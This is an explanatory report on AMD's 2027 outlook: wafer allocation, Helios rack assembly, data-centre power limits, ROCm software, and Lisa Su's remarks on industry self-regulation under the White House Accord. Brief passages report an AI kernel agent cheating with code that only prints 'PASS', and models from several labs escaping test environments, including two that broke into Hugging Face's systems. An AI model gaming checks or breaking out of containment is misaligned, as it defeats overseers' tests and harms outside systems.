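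AMD can choose between consumer and server products where they use the same parts. It builds many Ryzen desktop processors and 5th Gen EPYC server processors from the same type of die. As long as server customers want more than AMD can deliver, it could sell each die it puts in a desktop chip in a server processor instead, usually for more money. AMD also decides how many Radeon chips to order from TSMC and which products its engineers finish first. None of these decisions depends on the price of DDR5, although AMD loses fewer sales by favouring servers when the PC market is weak.

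Any such shift has probably been modest so far. AMD's gaming revenue fell by about $500 million from a year earlier, while its data centre revenue rose by about $4.2 billion. Even if AMD had moved all the lost gaming production to data centres, dollar for dollar, it would account for only about an eighth of the growth.

The choice will become clearer in 2027, when AMD is due to release consumer processors based on Zen 6, the design it uses in Venice. If AMD also makes them on the 2-nanometre process, each wafer it assigns to desktops will be unavailable for servers. A delay to the desktop chips while Venice shipped in large numbers would suggest that AMD had put servers first. An analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities expects AMD to use Samsung's foundry for gaming GPUs as well as CPUs from 2028. A deal with Samsung could ease the conflict over wafers, but those PCs would still need memory.

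## Racks, buildings and electricity: turning chips into usable computing power

An accelerator that AMD ships in 2027 adds no computing power until it is installed in a working rack, in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Su says AMD's customers have such buildings. The evidence mostly supports her for 2027, when slow rack assembly is the bigger risk. Limited electricity and local opposition are more likely to hold back the installations planned for 2028 and later.

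### What a Helios rack contains

A Helios rack is 120 centimetres wide, twice the width of an earlier open-standard rack, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. It has 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X accelerators and one 96-core Venice CPU, for a total of 72 accelerators and 18 CPUs. Another six trays hold network switches.

The rack has two main networks. The "scale-up" network connects the 72 accelerators to one another so they can work together on one large model. AMD's previous accelerators could be connected this way only in groups of up to eight. Each MI455X can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the others through 12 switch chips made by Broadcom. The "scale-out" network connects the rack to other racks, and AMD gives its top speed as 2.4 terabits (0.3 terabytes) a second per accelerator, a sixth as fast. Operators therefore try to keep the accelerators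 that exchange the most data in the same rack.

A rack can draw up to 246 kilowatts, about as much as 200 American homes use on average. The metal bar that distributes this power runs at 50 volts, so it must carry almost 5,000 amps. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the rack needs 385 litres of coolant a minute to remove it. If the coolant absorbs heat as well as water does, it leaves about 9°C warmer than it entered. AMD and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric have published a design for buildings that house these racks. In that design, liquid removes up to 84% of the heat, according to Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026), so the building still needs air cooling.

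### Who assembles it

AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion to get engineers who could design whole racks, then sold ZT's factories to Sanmina for $3 billion (The Next Platform, *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track*, 2026). Other companies build and sell the racks from AMD's design, which large cloud companies can adapt to their own data centres.

| Company | Known role in Helios |
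|---|---|
| Sanmina | Builds systems; probably assembled the first racks |
| Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec | Build systems |
| HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro | Due to start shipping systems in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Foxconn and Quanta | No confirmed role |

Su met Foxconn and Quanta in Taipei in October, but AMD's May list of Helios builders includes neither. They could be among the unnamed partners that AMD says will also ship systems, or Su may have discussed ordinary servers with them.

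More assemblers can build more racks only if they have the parts. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Broadcom is the only company selling a suitable switch chip. A shortage of those chips would delay every company building Helios racks.

### Production since the first shipments

SemiAnalysis told subscribers in February 2026 that manufacturing delays would push mass production of the Helios rack into the second quarter of 2027. Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data centre business, responded to rumours that the rack was overheating by telling investors, "We have no significant thermal issue." He added that AMD was highly confident of high-volume production in the second half of 2026.

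In July AMD announced that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). But an ABI Research note on the same AMD event put mass production in the second quarter of 2027. AMD made its first shipments on schedule. In November Su said that Helios was ramping up as planned and that five customers had quickly brought their first racks online. She also said production was still at an early stage, according to 东方财富网. Meta was still testing early systems, according to a Reuters report cited by 박.

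Both timetables could be roughly right, because AMD can ship thousands of accelerators to rack builders months before customers have thousands of finished racks running. AMD's forecasts imply that data centre revenue will rise by nearly $4 billion in the fourth quarter. That rise would be hard to explain without large shipments of the MI455X, but it wouldn't show how many racks are in use.

The July analysis by Shan and colleagues gives reasons for a slow ramp, starting with cabling. Inside the trays, AMD runs cables over the circuit boards, which slows assembly and gives each tray more places to fail. Nvidia had the same trouble with its earlier racks and removed the cables from its new Vera Rubin design, but too late for AMD to copy the change.

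The second is the backplane, the bundle of copper wiring at the back of the rack. Signals from the MI455X fade too much on their way to the switches, so up to 85% of the links need retimers, chips that read a weak signal and send on a clean copy. Each rack needs more than 550 of them, and technicians have to tune them when starting up the rack. Shan and colleagues also reported reliability problems with the backplane. Norrod's denial in February was about heat and didn't address these criticisms.

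The amount of wiring explains why even a low fault rate matters. The backplane contains 10,368 pairs of wires. If each pair independently has a probability $f$ of being faulty, the chance that a rack has no faulty pair is

$$(1 - f)^{10368}$$

With one fault per 100,000 pairs, 90% of racks would work first time, but only 35% would with one per 10,000. Both fault rates are invented. Technicians can repair a faulty rack, and some faults only slow it down, but each repair takes time and factory space. Assemblers usually get better at this with practice, so the problem is more likely to delay AMD's racks in early 2027 than to limit the whole year's output.

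### How many accelerators 3 gigawatts can run

AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. Estimating how many accelerators that represents requires an assumption about cooling and electrical losses. Engineers express these losses as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power a building draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. ABI Research reports a modelled PUE of 1.121 to 1.137 for the Schneider design at full load, so the calculation below uses 1.13, which means the building needs another 13 watts for every 100 watts of computing.

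If $P$ is the power of the site, $E$ is the PUE and $r$ is the power of one rack, the number of accelerators is

$$N = 72 \times \frac{P}{E \times r}$$

Dividing 3 gigawatts by 1.13 leaves about 2.65 gigawatts for computers. That is enough for 10,800 racks drawing 246 kilowatts each, which would hold 777,000 accelerators. Customers would have to bring about 30 racks into service every day of the year.

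| Assumption | Racks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10,800 | 777,000 |
| A tenth of computing power goes to storage and other equipment | 9,700 | 699,000 |
| Less efficient building, with a PUE of 1.3 | 9,400 | 675,000 |
| Racks draw 200 kilowatts instead of 246 | 13,300 | 956,000 |
| The 3 gigawatts excludes cooling and losses | 12,200 | 878,000 |

All these figures are below Morgan Stanley's forecast that AMD will make 1 million to 1.3 million MI450-series accelerators in 2027. In the basic case, each accelerator needs about 3.9 kilowatts including its share of everything else, so that many accelerators would require 3.9 to 5 gigawatts.

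Several things could explain the difference. Accelerators that AMD makes late in 2027 won't be running until 2028, and racks may rarely draw their maximum power. Meta has also ordered mainly a smaller version of the chip, with half the compute dies and memory stacks, which presumably uses less power. But if Morgan Stanley is right about production and customers have only 3 gigawatts ready, some accelerators will go unused until a building is ready for them.

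AMD's revenue forecasts fit the basic case better. They imply $28.5 billion to $38.5 billion in AI sales for 2027, or about $37,000 to $50,000 for each of 777,000 accelerators. That is a plausible range for a large accelerator and AMD's share of the equipment around it.

### Whether the buildings will be ready

According to Kovar, Su said in November that AMD knows which data centres its GPUs will go into. That is good evidence that customers have chosen sites for 2027, but it doesn't guarantee that contractors will finish them on time. If a 1-gigawatt site opened three months late, about 259,000 accelerators would stand idle for those three months.

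The customer couldn't necessarily move Helios racks to another site. Each is nearly twice as large as Nvidia's equivalent, so a hall laid out for Nvidia racks may have the wrong spacing, floor strength and pipework. The Schneider design also covers conversions of existing buildings, which should make moving the racks easier. It groups racks into clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts, enough for 42 racks if they use all the power. A 3-gigawatt plan would need about 255 of these clusters.

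The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about double what they use now. Its November *World Energy Outlook* lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency expects developers won't build them all, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

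The IEA forecasts less growth in AI electricity use than cloud companies' budgets imply. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), and the agency attributes three quarters of the forecast increase to AI. On average, AI would therefore add 77 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to about 9 gigawatts of continuous demand. Cloud companies' budgets for 2027 would pay for roughly 18 gigawatts of new AI capacity. Machines don't always run at full power, and 2027 may be an above-average year, but the gap suggests that some of the budgeted capacity will open late.

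Local opposition to data centres is also growing. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes most threaten projects that still need permission, whereas a data centre due to open in 2027 usually has its permits and is already under construction.

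Suppliers seem to expect the same timing. DIGITIMES reported on 30 November that AI server makers were still confident about 2027 and that pressure from power shortages and regulation would show in 2028. The regulation includes tighter American controls on renting out computing power abroad.

| Limit | In 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and packaging | Probably the main limit on AMD's output | New factories may help, but demand may grow too |
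| Rack assembly | Most serious in the first half | Could return with the next rack design |
| Buildings and grid connections | Delay individual sites | Likely to limit total installations |
| Local votes and regulation | Small effect on sites under construction | Fewer and slower new sites |

Rack assembly could become difficult again because AMD plans to change the design. Shan and colleagues expect AMD's next accelerator, the MI500, to connect 256 chips across three racks, which may require replacing some copper wiring with optical links. Assemblers would have to learn to build a new product just when they had mastered Helios.

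### When an AMD GPU can replace an Nvidia one

AMD accelerators can relieve the shortage of Nvidia's only if customers can run their models on either. Developers write most AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that works with both companies' chips. PyTorch passes the heavy calculations to kernels, short programs that engineers write and tune for a particular type of chip. Nvidia's kernels and tools are part of its CUDA platform, and AMD's equivalent is ROCm. A model can therefore run on an AMD accelerator with few changes, but it may run slowly until engineers tune the kernels for that chip.

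That lost speed can cancel out a lower price. AMD (2026) estimates that, for one model, Helios produces up to 30% more tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. Even with the full 30% advantage, Helios would produce fewer tokens per dollar than the Nvidia rack if a customer's software ran at less than about 77% (1/1.3) of the speed AMD assumes.

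Anthropic's experience is the most striking evidence that switching has become easier. Su told analysts in November that one Anthropic engineer, working with the company's AI model Claude, had got Anthropic's latest model running well on AMD's MI355X accelerators in a weekend. Shan and colleagues identify the engineer as Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute. Both companies benefit from this story, since AMD sells the accelerators and Anthropic sells Claude. Serving millions of users reliably also takes much more work than getting a model to run.

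OpenAI moved more gradually. Its executive Sachin Katti said in July that it had started with AMD's MI300 and moved on to later accelerators, according to Danton's *AMD’s Dr Lise Su announces strong demand for Helios as production begins*. By then, OpenAI had been working with Helios for three months, with engineers from both companies side by side, which is more help than most customers can expect from AMD.

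According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft stopped buying new AMD accelerators after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped the next two models. It has now returned to deploy Helios. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia, but by July it gave AMD a "great chance" if the company fixed its rack production and its engineers' shortage of GPUs.

By July, AMD's software had largely caught up at running a model on a single server, but it was weaker at spreading a model over many servers. Many of the largest models consist of hundreds of "experts", parts that each handle some of the work. DeepSeek-R1 has 256, so each accelerator has to hold 32 if the model is spread over eight accelerators, but only four if it is spread over 64. Holding fewer experts leaves each accelerator more memory for users' conversations, and Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times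 as much output per GPU from a similar change. Helios's 72-accelerator network is well suited to this method, but AMD's public software didn't yet support the method on the MI455X.

The MI455X also uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD must rewrite and retest many kernels. Anthropic's weekend on the MI355X is only partial evidence about Helios. In November AMD announced ROCm 10, which starts large clusters faster and handles faults better during long jobs, and Su said customers were running their latest models on Helios. Large laboratories can also write the missing software themselves.

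AMD's systems must be accurate as well as fast. Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on a mathematics test, instead of 94%, when AMD's software handled one particular number of requests at once. A customer might not notice such an error for some time, because the answers would still read fluently.

AI agents can now write and tune kernels, which weakens Nvidia's advantage in having more engineers. AMD's agent sped up one model on the MI355X by about 22%. AMD had to add safeguards against cheating, including a check for code that only prints "PASS". The agents also need accelerators to test their code, and AMD's engineers complain of having too few. AMD could improve its software faster by keeping more chips for itself, but it would have fewer to sell during a shortage.

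Some AMD accelerators are not substitutes for Nvidia's, even with good software. Meta chose its smaller version of the MI455X for recommendation systems, which select the posts and ads people see. Shan and colleagues report that Meta's large language model team has no interest in this chip and would prefer Nvidia's Rubin. If Meta keeps its AMD order, the racks could free Nvidia accelerators that now run recommendations, but the language model team would still be competing for new Nvidia accelerators.

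## Lisa Su on who should keep AI safe

In Taipei, Su said AI companies should work together to make AI safe, and she praised a White House meeting a week earlier where six of them signed a voluntary agreement. Su attended, but AMD did not sign. Under the agreement, outside auditors could start work at least a year before any American state law requires them, but the agreement sets no penalty for a company that ignores their findings.

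### What she said in Taipei

The claim that Su thinks AI should "police itself" comes from a headline. The article beneath it, *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply* (Stan, 2026), quotes her as saying only that the most important part is that "we work together as an ecosystem". The headline almost certainly means that the AI industry should regulate itself, because the article is about cooperation between companies, which it contrasts with the powers of European regulators. Read alone, the headline could also mean that AI systems should monitor other AI systems, which is plausible because developers already use AI models to check one another's work.

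The fullest account of her remarks, the Central News Agency's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發* (2026), supports the same reading. It reports Su as saying that companies should cooperate like an ecosystem and learn from one another, so that AI becomes useful and capable while staying very safe. Neither account mentions AI systems monitoring one another. In June she had said that "AI can't decide which problems are worth solving", according to Okemwa's *AMD's CEO says AI isn't smart enough* (2026). That suggests she wants people to keep making the important decisions, though a system that is bad at choosing problems could still be good at spotting faults.

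Even if it refers to the industry, "police itself" overstates what Su said. When reporters asked about the government's role in regulating AI, she praised the White House meeting and the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, and said they would help leading companies coordinate. She neither asked for new laws nor rejected them. The reports quote her only briefly, so she may have said more about regulation.

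The accounts also differ on how worried she is. AsiaOne reports that she said AI could be "incredibly good for the world" but that companies must be mindful of the risks. Stan reports that she said she did not believe AI would harm people. The Central News Agency quotes similar words, "I don't really believe that", as her answer to a question about an AI bubble. She may have dismissed both ideas, or one report may have attached her answer to the wrong question. Two of the three accounts have her warning about possible harm, so it would be wrong to conclude that she thinks AI is harmless.

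Su is clearer about how fast AI should develop. After Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for slower development, she replied that companies can bring a new technology to market quickly and also make it safe. She added that competition remained fierce and that the industry had to keep innovating as fast as possible. But safety tests take time, so a company that spends an extra month on them gives its rivals a month's lead. Cooperation helps only if the rivals agree to run the tests too, and keep to the agreement.

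### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable AI models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

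| Layer | Its job |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them |

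The controls have to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. If that happened again, the internal controls should detect it, and the internal team should find out why the controls hadn't prevented it. The auditor would then judge whether the repaired controls work. If managers ignored the auditor's report, the board committee would have to make them respond.

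The company does all of this internally except for the auditor's work, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. The government gains no new power to delay a model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". That phrase may explain the headline about Su a week later.

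The companies also had a large part in writing their own commitments. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, was the first to report that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He had discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Companies are more likely to keep promises they helped write, but they are also unlikely to write demanding ones.

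AMD's part was small. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) includes Su among 31 confirmed guests, and she told reporters in Taipei that she had gone. AsiaOne says the companies at the meeting agreed to work with "independent auditors", which is too broad because Microsoft and Amazon also attended but did not sign.

The Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, which is probably why AMD, which mainly sells chips, did not sign. Nvidia also sells chips, but it develops AI models too. That difference may shrink, because AMD recently announced that it would buy World Labs, an AI start-up founded by the researcher Fei-Fei Li, and Su said AMD was now innovating at every level from hardware to models. If AMD trained a frontier model, it would have to decide whether to accept the kind of audit that Su had praised other companies for accepting.

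### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force and the six signatories met and agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House statement for these dates. They do not apply to AMD, which was not one of the six signatories.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
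|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet every deadline even if its auditor had completed no work. Another problem is that companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would later be assessing its own work.

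The wording of the auditor's job has also changed. In the Accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work. Under the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The two jobs can lead to different results, because an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures may be satisfied even if those procedures miss a dangerous ability in the model.

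The Force has little power to correct any of this. It has no budget or legal authority, according to Stan's October article. But its leaders have authority in their main jobs. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the Force. The FTC can take legal action against companies that deceive customers, so a signatory that falsely advertised a clean audit might face a penalty, though it could still drop the audits openly.

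### Speed and technical knowledge

Huang is the most prominent defender of leaving safety largely to the industry. 鄒志中 (2026) gives two reasons for that view in *AI安全護欄誰說了算？*, a commentary partly sympathetic to him. Governments write rules slowly, so a rule for today's models may arrive when companies are already selling the next generation. Safety is also a technical problem, and a law can't supply the methods for restricting a model that can operate other software, detecting unexpected behaviour or stopping it at once.

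The Trump administration takes a similar position. It wants to rely on the industry's own expertise, Isenstadt and Curi report.

Huang said in September that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, and pointed to civil and criminal liability for AI agents that get out of control (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). He said he was not opposed to regulation, but called the current fears about AI laboratories a "distraction". Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring the government to understand each new model. But it usually applies only after someone has been hurt, and a court may struggle to establish which company's decision caused the harm.

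The timing of Illinois's audit law suggests that Huang's side is right that voluntary agreements can start sooner. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits start in 2028. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors three months after signing, so even if the auditors needed a year to produce their first reports, they could finish around the time the Illinois requirement begins.

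Developers know their models best, which is a good reason to involve them in designing the tests. But that doesn't mean they should also choose who marks the tests or decide what happens after a failure.

### Conflicts of interest and penalties

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said in September that self-regulation does not work and that companies may issue safety warnings partly to attract investors. Pope Leo XIV criticised Huang directly and, according to 鄒, questioned how the same person could launch a safety tool and argue against government limits on AI. 鄒 objects more generally that if a company develops a model, sets its safety standard and decides when to release it, nobody independent is supervising it.

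An outside auditor is supposed to solve that problem, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes a firm that agrees to examine only a few risks and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells audits of this kind, so she would profit from stricter standards. She asks the signatories to set those standards themselves and doesn't call for a law.

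A simple model shows what a penalty adds. Suppose a company gains $g$ by releasing a model before it has finished the safety tests. If the chance of getting caught is $p$ and the penalty is $F$, the company profits from cutting corners whenever

$$g > pF$$

The Accord has no fine, so $F$ is the damage to the company's reputation plus any liability it already faced. European Union law adds to $F$ because, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the chance of getting caught were 20% (an invented figure), the expected fine would be at most $300 million, or about two days' revenue.

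A company in a close race might accept a fine of 3%. The Commission's other powers may therefore matter more. It can demand an evaluation before a model goes on sale and restrict access to the European market, and both measures take away the gain from an early release.

The Illinois law differs from the Accord mainly in who has to comply and for how long. It applies to every developer that meets its definition, including any that stayed away from the White House or left without signing. A signatory can abandon the Accord when its finances or chief executive change, but only the legislature or a court can end the Illinois requirement. Audits required by law can still lack rigor, and Desai's questions about qualifications and conflicts of interest apply to the Illinois audits too.

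Some of the signatories don't see the Accord as a substitute for law. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and its text says governments may eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The evidence better supports the view that the Accord isn't a substitute for law. Voluntary audits are useful in 2027 because the Illinois requirement hasn't started, but that is no reason to rely on them once an honest report could hurt the company.

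### What AMD stands to gain

AMD sells more chips when companies deploy more AI, and most of its revenue comes from data centres. It also has a financial stake in how freely the signatories can operate. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together plan to install up to 14 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD has agreed to invest in Anthropic. AMD's chief executive would probably prefer a safety policy that doesn't slow these companies down, whether or not it was best for the public. Her support therefore adds little to the evidence that voluntary coordination is enough.

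Su's financial interest doesn't show that she is wrong or insincere. The dates in Illinois support her claim that companies can organise audits faster than legislatures can, and its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. Desai has a financial interest too, but the Accord does leave "independent" undefined.

AMD also has some commercial reasons to support stronger rules. A serious accident could frighten customers or lead governments to restrict AI suddenly, and either would hurt sales. Safety tests run on accelerators, so stricter testing could increase demand for them. But AMD would bear only a small part of the damage from an accident and the public would bear most of the rest, so a level of risk that makes commercial sense for AMD could be too high for everyone else.

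Su's defence of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, raises the same issue. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Su responded that open source gives people "transparency and control", according to *AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach* (2026). AMD benefits from open models because customers can run them on its chips without the developer's permission. But Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to contain the attack, which supports her point. Openness also limits what coordination between leading companies can achieve, because an agreement between six developers doesn't bind someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.
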